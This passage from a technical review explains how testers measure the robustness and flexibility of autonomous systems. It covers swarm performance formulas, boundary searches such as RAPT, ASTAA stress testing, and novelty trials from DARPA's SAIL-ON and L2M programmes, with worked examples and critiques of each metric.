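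Testers can also plot a ship's capability over time, before, during and after a disturbance, and read Gorman and Payne's measures of loss and recovery off the curve. For example, a hypothetical ship that can make 20 knots might lose an engine, slow to 8 knots, and be making 16 knots half an hour later. Its speed drops by 60%, then recovers at an average rate of 16 knots per hour to 80% of the original, which is enough if the mission requires 14 knots. A report that gave only the final speed would leave out the drop to 8 knots and the half hour of recovery.

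Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, define two kinds of robustness, adaptability and reliability. When a gust hits a drone, its control program is adaptable if the drone returns to its path within a set time, however far it was blown off, and reliable if the drone hardly leaves the path. Because wind is random, they compare the whole distribution of outcomes at each moment, with and without the disturbance, so that one lucky flight does not count as evidence of robustness.

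### Four formulas for robot swarms

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local sensing and communication, with no central controller. Researchers often assume that swarms cope well with failures because no single robot is essential. Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023) objected in *Swarm Performance Indicators* that few had tested this assumption, and proposed formulas to make it testable.

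The example is a simulated warehouse with a 10-by-10-metre storage space. The robots have no map. They wander, pick up items, and carry requested ones to a delivery area, which they find by following signals from robots that have recently been there. Performance, P, is the number of items the swarm delivers in 500 seconds, in the order requested.

Scalability, S, compares the growth in deliveries with the growth in the swarm when m robots join the original N:

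S = [(P_new − P_old) / P_old] / (m / N)

A positive S means that the larger swarm delivers more. An S above 1 means that deliveries grew by a larger percentage than the number of robots. Going from 30 to 40 robots (33.3% more) raised deliveries from 33 to 45 (36.4% more), so S is 1.09. Going from 100 to 150 robots (50% more) lowered deliveries from 74 to 69 (6.8% fewer), so S is −0.14. Presumably the robots had begun to get in each other's way.

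Robustness, R, concerns robots that fail but stay on the floor. If P₀ is performance with all N robots working and P_F is performance after m of them have failed, then

R = (P_F − P₀) / P₀ + m / N

A positive R means that the swarm lost a smaller share of its deliveries than of its robots. Fault tolerance, FT, uses a third measurement, P_S, which is performance after someone has taken the m robots away altogether:

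FT = (P_F − P₀) / P₀ − (P_S − P₀) / P₀

This is positive when leaving the broken robots on the floor is more useful than removing them. A robot with a broken gripper might still pass on useful signals, while one with broken wheels might block an aisle.

Milner and colleagues broke one, two and then three robots in a swarm of 25, in four ways. The table compares the number of deliveries the swarm made with the number it made when they removed those robots instead.

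| Robots affected | Removed | Always signal "delivery area" | Cannot pick up | Cannot communicate | Cannot deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 1 | 39 | 41 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 2 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 12 |

Most of these faults had little effect. One robot unable to deliver caused no loss, but with two such robots (8% of the swarm), the swarm lost 62% of its deliveries, so R is −0.54. The swarm has to fill requests in order, so a robot that is holding the next item but cannot hand it over delays all the others. FT is −0.51, so the swarm would have performed far better without the two robots.

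The last formula covers a change in some outside condition x, such as the width of the warehouse:

A = [(P_new − P₀) / P₀] / |(x_new − x₀) / x₀| + 1

Milner and colleagues call A adaptability, and count a swarm as adaptable if A is above zero, which means that performance fell by a smaller percentage than the condition changed. Under the definitions used here, A measures robustness, because it shows whether performance holds up and not whether the robots changed their behavior.

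### What the scores depend on

The scalability score, S, depends heavily on the baseline. Growing to 40 robots gives an S of 1.09 when the baseline is 30 robots, which delivered 33 items, but only 0.55 when it is 20 robots, which delivered 29. The 33 may also be too low, since 25 robots delivered 39 items in the fault experiment. If the settings were the same, the run with 30 robots was probably unlucky, and part of the growth from 30 to 40 was a return to normal. Milner and colleagues do not report how many runs each figure is based on, so readers cannot calculate how much the results vary by chance.

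A chance difference of one delivery can change whether a swarm counts as robust. When three robots falsely signalled the delivery area, the swarm made 35 deliveries and had an R of 0.02, which counts as robust. With 34 deliveries, R would have been −0.01.

A deeper problem with the formula for A is that the same loss of performance gives a higher score when the change in conditions is larger. When the warehouse was widened from 0.5 to 2 metres, an increase of 300%, deliveries fell by 83%, from 47 to 8. A was still 0.72, and the swarm counted as adaptable. It would have scored 0.67 even if it had delivered nothing. When the number of stored items rose from 60 to 70, deliveries fell by only 30%, from 44 to 31, but A was −0.77 and the swarm counted as not adaptable. No system can lose more than 100% of its performance, so A cannot fall below zero once a condition has doubled.

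Units can change the score too. Converting metres to feet doesn't affect A, because the percentage change stays the same, but converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does, because the two scales have different zeros. Suppose a robot loses 40% of its performance when the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius. That is a 100% increase, so A is 0.6. In Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68 degrees, a 36% increase, so A is −0.11. If the baseline is zero, as it would be for a truck that starts with no jamming, the formula divides by zero. A degradation curve avoids these problems because it shows performance at each level of jamming without dividing one percentage by another.

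The choice of failure mode may matter most. In the table, the swarm copes well with three broken robots under three of the failure modes, but two are enough to cripple it under the mode in the last column. Milner and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the failure mode, the number of failures and the full set-up with every score. They also recommend testing one mode at a time so that it is clear what a score refers to. Testing modes separately is sensible for diagnosis, but it leaves combinations untested, and an enemy who understood the delivery queue would try to cause the type of failure in the last column.

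All four scores are relative, so a bad system can still score well. A swarm that delivers five items with or without broken robots counts as robust, though it delivers too few to be useful. Conversely, Milner and colleagues point out that 31 deliveries might be perfectly acceptable to a user even though the swarm failed their test. Testers should report raw performance alongside the score.

### Comparing whole curves

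The warehouse formulas use only the total at the end of each run, so a swarm that stops completely for four minutes and then catches up gets the same score as one that never stopped. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore the time a swarm takes to repair itself.

Harwell and Gini (2020), in *Improved Swarm Engineering*, measure how much a disturbance changes a simulated swarm's performance over time. They record how fast the swarm collects objects at each moment, once under ideal conditions and once with the disturbance. They then calculate the distance between the two curves using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis to line up similar shapes before adding up the remaining gaps. A smaller distance means the disturbance made less difference.

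For example, suppose a swarm should collect 5, 5, 3, 5, 5 and 5 objects in six successive minutes, but actually collects 5, 5, 5, 3, 5 and 5. Compared minute by minute, the curves differ by two objects in both the third and fourth minutes. Dynamic time warping matches the two 3s and gives a distance of zero. That suits a warehouse, where it doesn't matter whether the slow minute comes third or fourth. For a gun defending a base against mortar rounds, a one-minute delay could by itself be a failure, so testers would need to limit how far the method may shift the curves or measure delay separately.

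Harwell and Gini apply this distance to noisy sensors and motors, which they class as robustness, and to changes outside the swarm, which they class as flexibility. One of their flexibility scores is best when performance stays constant while conditions vary, so it also measures robustness as the term is used here. Another is best when performance rises and falls in proportion to conditions. They use a sum instead of a distance for robots that leave the swarm or break down. The sum compares the swarm's performance with the performance expected if output fell in proportion to the time that robots were missing. This reasoning is close to that behind R.

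They averaged 192 simulated runs of 10,000 seconds for each setting, so chance is much less likely to have distorted these results, as it may have done with the 30-robot figure. They tested four control programs, ranging from robots that wander at random until they bump into something useful to robots that divide the work among themselves and set up their own drop-off points. In the warehouse, all four began to behave differently once the standard deviation of the added noise reached about 0.017, and two began to break down. In a simulated outdoor search with moving targets, three of the four deteriorated sharply at a standard deviation somewhere between 0.01 and 0.05.

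The robots that wandered at random handled noise about as well as those running the most sophisticated program, because they hardly used their sensors. Robots that remembered where they had seen objects did worse, because their memories filled with errors. Adding intelligence to a machine can make it less robust, at least to bad data. Harwell and Gini also mention earlier work in which larger swarms were less robust than smaller ones, contrary to the usual assumption.

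A distance between curves has no natural pass mark, whereas R has one at zero, though it may be arbitrary. A distance of 400 means little until someone compares it with another program's distance on the same task. The distance measure also treats the undisturbed curve as ideal, so a swarm that did better under the disturbance would get a worse score.

Both swarm studies simulate civilian robots that face no adversary. They show how to calculate robustness and where the calculations go wrong, but their numbers can't be used to predict how a military swarm would perform.

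### Searching for the performance boundary

Testers who want a degradation curve for one factor can space their runs evenly, but they can find the point where the system starts failing in fewer runs by repeatedly halving the gap between a success and a failure. Suppose a simulated truck succeeds in dry weather, starts failing at 40 millimetres of rain an hour, and still fails at 60. Thirteen runs at five-millimetre intervals would locate the change to within five millimetres. With halving, testers would try 30, see a success, try 45, see a failure, and continue from there. Eight runs, including the two at the ends, would locate the change to within one millimetre.

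Halving works only with a single factor and a single boundary. If the truck also failed between 10 and 12 millimetres, the search would never test that range. A real mission has many factors, so the boundary between success and failure is a surface of unknown shape, possibly in several pieces.

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, or RAPT, extends the idea to several factors. A team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed it for military test ranges, which can afford very few live runs, as Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) explain in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*. It treats the vehicle's software as a black box and works only from the scenario that goes in and the score that comes out:

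1. Test designers list the factors that can vary, such as obstacle positions, sensor quality or mission objectives, and the range of each.
2. The tool runs a set of scenarios in a simulator and scores the vehicle on each one.
3. It fits a statistical model, known as Gaussian process regression, to the scores. For any scenario that it has not yet run, the model gives a predicted score, the steepness of the predicted scores around that point, and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
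4. It picks new scenarios where the predicted scores are steep and the uncertainty is high. Steepness draws the search towards likely boundaries, and uncertainty keeps it from running the same neighbourhood over and over.
5. It runs those scenarios, updates the model and repeats.
6. When the simulation budget runs out, it groups the scenarios by outcome and picks out pairs that lie close together but ended differently. These mark the boundary, and testers can choose live tests from among them.

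Mullins and colleagues tried the search on a simulated undersea vehicle that had to cross a two-kilometre area to a goal, then return to a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres on a side, could lie anywhere in between, so the search had six factors, the east and north coordinates of each obstacle. The vehicle kept estimating the distance left to travel and headed for the recovery point if its remaining charge would not cover that distance. Moving an obstacle slightly could lengthen the detour just enough to make the vehicle turn back before reaching the goal. The tool scored reaching the goal and reaching the recovery point separately, so it could distinguish a vehicle that turned back safely from one that was lost. The team kept the vehicle's software simple so that there would be boundaries to find.

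They give figures only for a different test, on mathematical functions whose boundaries they knew in advance. In that test, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs needed by a standard method that spaces tests evenly. Adding a third factor to one of the functions greatly increased the number of runs the search needed, although it still did better than even spacing. The step that identifies boundary scenarios gave mixed results. On a function with sharp edges, one version of it found 88% of the scenarios near a boundary with two factors and 61% with three, with no false alarms in either case. Another version found 33% with two factors and 89% with three, but about 16% of the scenarios it picked out with three factors were false alarms. Both versions had three times as many runs in the three-factor test.

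The published evidence for RAPT is good for artificial functions of two or three factors but limited for vehicles. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018), a later paper from the same group, develops the method and sorts scenarios by how well they reveal changes in a vehicle's behaviour. The Department of Defense's estimate of billions to trillions of situations implies far more than six factors, and test designers would have to decide which few of those factors to search.

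A boundary search also does not give a failure rate. If half of the simulated runs fail, that is because the tool selects conditions near the boundary between success and failure, where about half of runs would fail. To estimate a failure rate, an analyst would still need to know how often missions fall on each side of the boundary, which depends on the mix of conditions in the war.

### Stress-testing the software

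The components of a vehicle's software send each other messages about speed, position, obstacles and plans. In a project called Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA), a team at Carnegie Mellon University tested robots by corrupting those messages. Over five years, the team tested 17 robots, autonomy systems and software libraries and found hundreds of bugs (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018, *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*). The systems included planning software for an autonomous helicopter and an unmanned naval vessel, and a kit that makes ground vehicles autonomous.

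ASTAA sits between the robot's components and passes most messages along unchanged. In some messages, it replaces a value with one from a dictionary of troublesome values, such as infinity or an extremely large number, while the robot keeps running. Monitors then check whether any program has crashed or frozen, and whether the robot has broken a safety rule such as a speed limit. Testing a running robot matters because many faults appear only once it has started up and is doing something. The team could determine whether 133 of the bugs needed ordinary messages before or after the corrupted one, and 74 did.

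One vehicle compared its current speed with its limit. The dictionary includes "not a number", a special value that computers produce for calculations such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is greater than something is false, so when the team substituted it for the speed, the vehicle never detected that it was above the limit and kept accelerating. Another vehicle could exceed its limit in reverse because its software treated backward speeds as negative numbers, which are always below the limit.

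Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 of the bugs, from 11 projects. About 69% showed up as crashes or freezes, but that share is misleading because some of the systems had no written safety rules to break. In one system that had such rules, 64% of the bugs violated a safety rule without any crash or freeze. The speeding vehicle is an example, and a maintenance log that recorded only crashes and freezes would miss it.

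Most of the bugs were easy to trigger and would have been easy to prevent. A single bad value in a single field triggered 42% of them. Simple checks on individual values would have prevented 58 bugs, and checks that related values agree would have prevented another 40. Neither kind of check would have prevented the remaining 14. The systems were mostly prototypes, so finished products may have fewer of these faults.

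A team that tests for twice as long, or has a longer list of safety rules, will probably find more bugs in the same robot, so the number of bugs found doesn't measure robustness. Some of the same researchers did calculate a failure rate in an earlier project, Ballista. Most of the 30 systems they tested, including several versions of Windows, failed on more than 10% of the deliberately bad inputs. Such rates can be used to compare systems tested with the same dictionary of inputs, but they don't predict how often those systems will fail in use, where bad inputs are much rarer.

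Some of the faults may also be impossible to trigger from outside the robot. *Robustness Inside Out Testing* (Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that starts from a bug in a single component and works outwards to find an input at the robot's external interface that triggers it. The method found a bug in a real system that existing techniques would have missed. Working in this order seems more useful for military testers, since an enemy can usually act on the robot only from outside.

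ASTAA is best at finding values that make no sense. In Middleton's example, the vehicle computes a spacing of 700 metres when the true spacing is 1,000. No check on the message alone would catch this error, because 700 is valid, in range and consistent with the other values. The error happened earlier, when the vehicle misread its surroundings.

### Altered images and signals

To test for misreadings, testers alter what the sensors receive. They take a set of images with known answers, measure how many the recognition software gets right, and then degrade the same images step by step with blur, fog, smoke, electronic noise or partial cover. They plot accuracy against severity, as with the mud. For a military recogniser, the relevant alterations also include camouflage netting, decoys, battle damage and heat sources that confuse an infrared camera.

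Suppose a recogniser identifies 92% of tanks in clear images, 85% through light smoke and 40% through heavy smoke. The average over the three is 72%, which hides the weakness in heavy smoke. An overall failure rate hides a weakness to jamming in the same way, so testers should report each condition separately.

Deliberate deception needs a different kind of test. Fog obscures a tank at random, but someone designing a pattern to paint on the tank can try thousands of versions and keep the one that fools the software most often. Software that is highly accurate under random noise can therefore have close to zero accuracy against a chosen pattern. Similarly, the Go program KataGo beat ordinary opponents but lost to one trained against it. A tester who reports robustness to altered images therefore has to say who or what chose the alterations, how many attempts they had, and whether they had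 access to the software.

Even a careful accuracy curve measures the recogniser's performance rather than the mission's. If a drone watches a tank for ten seconds, missing it in one frame out of five may not affect the mission, as long as the misses are scattered. But if a painted pattern causes the misses, the drone may miss the tank in every frame, and watching longer won't help.

Much recent work aims to automate such tests. The white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) proposes borrowing OpenSBT, an open-source tool that searches for driving scenarios in which a car's automatic emergency braking fails. Its developers validated it in two simulators with the car-parts company DENSO, and later added fault injection. A drone's navigation or target-identification software would replace the car, and the search would look for the jamming or image alterations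 that do the most damage instead of the shortest distance to a collision. The search method should transfer because it does not depend on what it is searching for. It is less certain that the simulators can produce realistic jamming, and the white paper lists jamming, spoofing and the loss of sensors as next steps.

*LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) uses AI agents to write simulation tests for small drones. The agents produced valid scripts in all 25 trials, with two flight controllers, and analysed flight logs from seven kinds of sensor failure. Valid scripts save labour, but a valid script can still be too easy to expose a fault.

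### Errors in the simulator

Simulation can reveal many of a robot's faults, although engineers often suspect that the worst ones appear only in the field. *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) examined 228 fixed bugs in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that runs on more than a million drones, boats and ground vehicles. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, only 10 bugs needed physical hardware to trigger or observe, and only 22 depended on surroundings such as wind or hills. *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, from the French robotics laboratory LAAS, describes a civilian robot for which simulation reproduced most of the failures seen in the field.

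This is encouraging for software bugs, with some reservations. Timperley and colleagues mostly judged whether a simulator could reproduce each bug from the record of its repair, and someone who already knows where a fault is can easily design a scenario that exposes it. Simple bugs may also be over-represented because they are easier to report and repair. ArduPilot mainly steers vehicles along routes set by people, so its bugs may only partly resemble those of a machine that has to distinguish a tank from a tractor. More than a third of the bugs appeared only under particular settings, so testers will miss them if they run even a good simulator in only one configuration.

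A simulator that can reproduce a failure may be of little help if engineers simulate the conditions that cause it only after the failure. In 2016, the software on a European Mars lander registered a landing while the lander was still kilometres above the surface, and the lander crashed, at a cost of about $350 million. Investigators later recreated the conditions in simulation, and the simulated lander crashed too.

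A more serious problem is error in the simulator, which is worst close to a performance boundary. The truck in the earlier example fails in simulation above 40 millimetres of rain an hour. If the simulator makes rain slightly too transparent, the real truck might fail above 33. The simulated and real trucks would then have the same result for 88% of rain levels between zero and 60 millimetres. But a boundary search would put most of its runs near 40, and between 35 and 45 millimetres the simulator would be wrong half the time, because the real truck would fail between 35 and 40 where the simulated one succeeds.

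A small error in the simulated rain can reverse the result of a scenario near the boundary between success and failure, but it changes nothing where the truck succeeds easily or fails badly. The method that finds informative scenarios most efficiently therefore concentrates on those where the simulator is least trustworthy. The simulator can also produce failures that would not happen in reality, and engineers may waste months fixing them.

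RAPT is meant to choose live tests, and this is a good reason to run them. Real runs at 36 and 38 millimetres would both fail, and the testers could then reduce the rainfall until the truck succeeded. A few runs placed this way would correct the boundary better than many in light rain, where everyone already agrees on the outcome. Running the same scenario in several simulators also helps, because disagreement between them is a sign that a result depends on how the rain was modelled. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* recommends this approach, drawing on research on cars. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence, since they can share a mistake.

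A simulation search can't find a failure boundary along a factor that the designers left out. A truck that misses a bridge when the sun is directly behind the bridge will cross it every time in a simulator without glare. Robustness scores therefore apply only to the disturbances the designers included, and measuring a system's response to novelty needs a different kind of test.

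## Measuring flexibility by changing the situation

To measure flexibility, testers change something about the task partway through a test without telling the system or its designers. They might let the water truck cross the same bridge for several weeks and then close the bridge. They would record whether the truck detects the change, how many deliveries it loses at first, how long it takes to find another route, and how well it does afterward.

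### Trials with an unannounced change

From 2019 to 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, ran a programme of such tests called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). Ten teams built agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal), and six other teams tested them. Researchers who test their own agents cannot really surprise them, as Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introduction to open-world AI*, so DARPA kept the designers from learning what the testers would change. It also required each agent to work in several domains, such as Monopoly, Minecraft and image recognition, which made it harder to tailor an agent to one of them.

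Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out the steps of a trial:

1. The agent trains on the ordinary version of the task.
2. The trial begins with more of the same, for example ordinary games of Monopoly.
3. At a point the agent cannot know in advance, the testers change something, and the change stays until the trial ends.
4. Throughout the trial, the testers record the agent's score in each game and its estimate of the probability that something has changed.
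5. The testers reset the agent to its initial state and start another trial.

A baseline agent goes through the same trials. It is good at the ordinary task but cannot detect a change or adapt to it.

A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent's first alarm comes after the change. Testers report the share of correct detections, the average delay before the alarm, and the share of trials with a false alarm. Ordinary accuracy scores would mislead them. Pinto and colleagues point out that balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates before and after the change, gives 50% both to an agent that raises the alarm in every game and to one that never does.

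False alarms can disable a real vehicle. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) discusses planning software for an unmanned undersea vehicle. Engineers had developed the software in a simple simulator. In the open sea, such software keeps detecting mismatches between its sensor readings and its model of the world, and it replans so often that the vehicle may freeze or drift off course. The engineers solved this by grouping sensor readings into ranges, so that small differences no longer counted as mismatches.

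### Novelty reaction performance

Novelty reaction performance, or NRP, is the agent's performance after the change divided by the baseline agent's performance before it:

NRP = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before)

Suppose two trucks each make 100 runs before the bridge closes and 100 runs afterwards, with these invented success rates:

| Truck | Before | First 10 runs after | Last 10 runs after | All 100 runs after |
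|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Adaptive | 80% | 20% | 80% | 60% |

The adaptive truck's NRP is 60 / 80, or 0.75. Over the first ten runs it is 20 / 80, or 0.25, and over the last ten it is 1, which means the truck has fully recovered. SAIL-ON's testers also compared the two agents after the change by dividing the adaptive agent's performance by the sum of both agents' performances. Here that gives 60 / (60 + 15), or 0.80. A score of 0.5 would mean that the adaptive truck and the baseline performed equally well.

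Pinto and colleagues use the name NRP for a different formula, whose denominator is the baseline's earlier performance plus the agent's later performance. With this formula, the same truck scores 60 / (80 + 60), or 0.43, and full recovery gives 0.5 instead of 1. Published NRP scores are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

Both formulas measure the agent against the baseline's earlier performance rather than the agent's own, so a very good agent can lose most of its ability and still score well. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, built a Monopoly agent that played trials of 100 games against three baseline opponents. Before any change, it won 76% of its games. The table shows its results after independent testers changed the game.

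| Kind of change | Games won: easy | Medium | Hard | Trials correctly detected: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 71% | 65% | 29% | 40% | 47% | 48% |
| New values, such as rents | 70% | 94% | 62% | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Rearranged board | 75% | 78% | 82% | 52% | 32% | 32% |

The worst result is 29%, less than half the agent's original win rate. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues do not report the baseline agent's win rate, but one of four equal players would win about 25% of games. With that baseline, the agent's NRP would be 1.16, which looks like more than full recovery.

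The agent won 82% of games after the hard rearrangements of the board, although it correctly detected the change in only 32% of those trials. It calculated the value of each move from the current state of the board, so it could handle many new layouts without recognising that they were new. Holder and colleagues also found across the programme that reacting well did not depend directly on detecting the change accurately, and that being able to describe a change did not help agents much in adapting to it. Some agents hardly lost any performance because their methods did not depend on what the testers changed. In the terms used here, those agents were robust, not flexible, and NRP does not measure the difference.

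The difficulty labels did not predict the results well either. The agent did better on hard rearrangements than on easy ones, and medium changes in values raised its win rate to 94%, perhaps because they hurt its opponents more. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure a change's difficulty in advance, partly because it depends on the agent.

### Immediate loss, recovery time and final level

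A single ratio also doesn't show whether an agent lost a little for a long time or a lot for a short time. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports three numbers separately. The immediate loss is the success rate before the change minus the success rate straight after it, before any new learning. The time to adapt is how long the agent then takes to reach a stable success rate, and the third number is that stable rate.

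They tested four agents in a simple grid world, where the agents had to gather materials and build a pogo stick. Two agents combined a planner with machine learning, and two used machine learning alone. All four succeeded every time before the changes. The table compares the simpler agent of each type on two of the five changes, with results averaged over ten runs.

| Change | Agent | Immediate loss | Steps to adapt | Final success rate |
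|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence around the trees | Planner with learning | 41 points | 66,400 | 95% |
| Fence around the trees | Learning only | 100 points | 701,760 | 92% |
| Crafting table on fire | Planner with learning | 100 points | 252,000 | 95% |
| Crafting table on fire | Learning only | 100 points | 127,200 | 96% |

The final success rates differ by only a few points, but the recovery times for the fence differ by more than a factor of ten. Goel and colleagues write that the agents with planners adapted faster to every change, but their figures show that these agents adapted more slowly to the fire.

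Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *NovGrid*, switching which of two keys opened a door after an agent had trained for 500,000 steps. The agent's reward fell to 0.05, barely above the zero earned by acting at random, and took about 300,000 more steps to settle at 0.8. For military use, the time to adapt may matter more than the final reward. An agent in a game can practice for 300,000 steps in an afternoon, but a truck at a closed bridge might get only a few attempts before the outpost runs out of water.

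A change can also make a task easier. In another of Goel and colleagues' tests, a chest appeared that held every ingredient for the pogo stick. The agents with planners never used it, because their old plan still worked and they looked for alternatives only when an action failed. Their performance didn't drop, so a test that scores only losses and recovery would give them full marks even though they missed the opportunity. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* argues that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that it gains from disruption.

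### Scenario Zero

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applies the SAIL-ON design to air combat. In a simulation called Scenario Zero, an AI agent controls a fighter aircraft that has to destroy an enemy ammunition store and evade two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent completes the mission and the aircraft survives as long as the missiles have the range the agent learned, but when the range increases, the missiles shoot the aircraft down before it reaches the store. The agent does not recognise that the situation is new, so it keeps sending aircraft and losing them, even though nothing on any of them had broken before the missile hit.

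The paper presents a plan and reports no win rates, detection rates or NRP scores for any agent. The lost aircraft are an illustration of a problem rather than an experimental finding. Holder and colleagues write that by the end of SAIL-ON every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and in a separate military one, but they give no scores for the military domain.

The eight types come from a list that SAIL-ON's researchers drew up for all domains. Chadwick and colleagues give examples for Scenario Zero:

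| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals of their own | A civilian town that the aircraft must not hit |
| 2. Agents | The capabilities of those with goals | Missiles with a longer range |
| 3. Actions | What other agents can do | A launcher that can move |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | A launcher close to a no-fire site |
| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several parties | A launcher that moves towards the aircraft |
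| 6. Rules | Constraints on everyone | A delay between every order to fire and the shot |
| 7. Goals | What other agents are trying to do | Launchers that hunt the aircraft instead of guarding the store |
| 8. Events | Developments during the mission | An enemy fighter that appears halfway through |

The levels do not rank changes by difficulty, and some changes fit more than one level. One of the paper's examples, a sensor that breaks and stops sending data, is the kind of component fault that robustness tests cover. The list is most useful for checking that tests include different kinds of change. For example, a tester who has tried twelve missile ranges has covered only level 2.

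Within a type, testers choose an easy, medium or hard version. For missile range, Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing the distance from a normal distribution with a mean of 50, 55 or 60 kilometres and a standard deviation of 2, 2.5 or 3 kilometres, respectively. These distributions overlap, so a medium missile would have a shorter range than an easy one about one time in 17, and a hard missile would have a shorter range than a medium one about one time in ten. The team planned to start with fixed values of 50, 55 and 60 kilometres, which avoids the overlap. They do not state what range the agent learned in Scenario Zero. If it was 50 kilometres, as in another of the paper's examples, the fixed easy version would not change the range.

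The agent scores 1 if it destroys the store without losing an aircraft. It scores 0.5 if it aborts the mission in time without losses, and 0 if it fails to destroy the store and either loses aircraft or exceeds the time limit. The rules don't specify a score for destroying the store but losing an aircraft, an outcome a commander might well accept.

An agent that aborts every mission would average 0.5 without detecting any change, though Chadwick and colleagues treat that score as a sign of detection. An agent that succeeds on half of its missions and loses aircraft on the other half would also average 0.5. Testers can avoid misreading the score by scoring detection separately, which Chadwick and colleagues propose to do with Pinto and colleagues' measures. Testers should also run missions with no change, in which aborting is an error.

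### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

SAIL-ON's testers reset each agent after a trial, so their measures do not show whether an agent forgets the old situation while learning the new one. A truck that has learned to use a ford should still be able to use the bridge once engineers rebuild it. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) programme, which began in 2018, examined this problem. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) defines five measures, illustrated here with an invented truck that learns to drive first on mud and then on snow.

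| Measure | What it compares | No-change or parity value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later performance on a learned task, minus performance when first learned | 0 | After snow training, deliveries on mud fall from 80% to 72%: −8 |
| Forward transfer | Performance on a new task after learning another, divided by performance before | 1 | Mud training raises deliveries on snow from 20% to 30%: 1.5 |
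| Backward transfer | Performance on an old task after learning another, divided by performance before | 1 | Deliveries on mud fall from 80% to 72%: 0.9 |
| Relative performance | Performance against a specialist with similar practice on that one task | 1 | 72% against the specialist's 90%: 0.8 |
| Sample efficiency | Level reached and practice needed, against the same specialist | 1 | The same level with half the practice: 2 |

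A system has to exceed the value in the third column to count as showing that aspect of lifelong learning. Five teams applied the measures to systems in simulators, including household robots, drones, cars and a player of the strategy game StarCraft II.

The household-robot team compared two ways of learning to recognise objects. One had a sample efficiency of 3.40 but a performance maintenance of −20.81, so it learned quickly but forgot a great deal. The team chose to develop the other, which scored 1.61 and −0.44, because it was more stable. The drone team found that a component for consolidating memories raised forward transfer from 10.47 to 11.69 but lowered performance maintenance from 1.68 to 0.56.

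The driving team's system had a setting that controlled how strongly it protected old skills. Reducing this to a tenth of its usual value raised relative performance from 1.57 to 2.07, but more than halved sample efficiency, from 7.07 to 3.23. Performance maintenance also seemed to improve, from −2.73 to 0.26, though this could be chance. The team suggests that weaker protection may have reduced forgetting because the system practised each task in short, interleaved sessions, so strong protection preserved skills that it had only half learned.

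Baker and colleagues see two trade-offs in these results, between keeping old skills and transferring them to new tasks, and between keeping old skills and learning quickly. Their evidence that the first holds generally is thin. Forward transfer passed its threshold in 13 of 18 configurations and performance maintenance in only 3, but the thresholds may not be equally demanding, and the correlation between the two measures was just 0.06. The correlation for the second trade-off was −0.25, which is in the expected direction but weak. Designers can expect trade-offs within a particular system, as the teams found, but these results don't establish that every flexible system must lose old skills.

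The programme also tried and failed to measure whether systems recovered faster from drops in performance as they gained experience. Some systems never returned to their earlier level, so they had no recovery time to measure. In others, scores fluctuated so much that the researchers could not tell when recovery had happened. SAIL-ON avoids this problem by scoring the first tenth of the games after a change, which can be done whether or not the agent recovers.

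### Counting options before a system exists

All of these tests need a working agent, but at the design stage planners can count the options or roles a design leaves open. In *Robustness and Adaptability Analysis of Future Military Air Transportation Fleets*, Wesolkowski, Mazurek and colleagues (2009) generated 100 possible years of missions and 45,495 fleets, using made-up data for ten types of aircraft. They called a fleet robust to the years it could handle with its existing aircraft, and adaptable to those it could handle after a small purchase of extra aircraft.

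About 5,000 fleets could handle more than 90% of the years without buying anything. With 1% more money, more than 10,000 could, and with 5% more, almost all could. But the years were very similar. When the researchers multiplied the number of missions in each year by a random factor between one and two, a 5% increase in money helped far less. The adaptability score therefore depended as much on the range of futures in the model as on the fleets.

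They also counted the ways a fleet could grow. One fleet had three useful ways to spend an extra 1%, which led to 23 possible fleets at 2%, but only four of those 23 could gain further capability within a 3% limit. A planner who counted only the first three options would not see that the other 19 fleets could not improve further within that limit.

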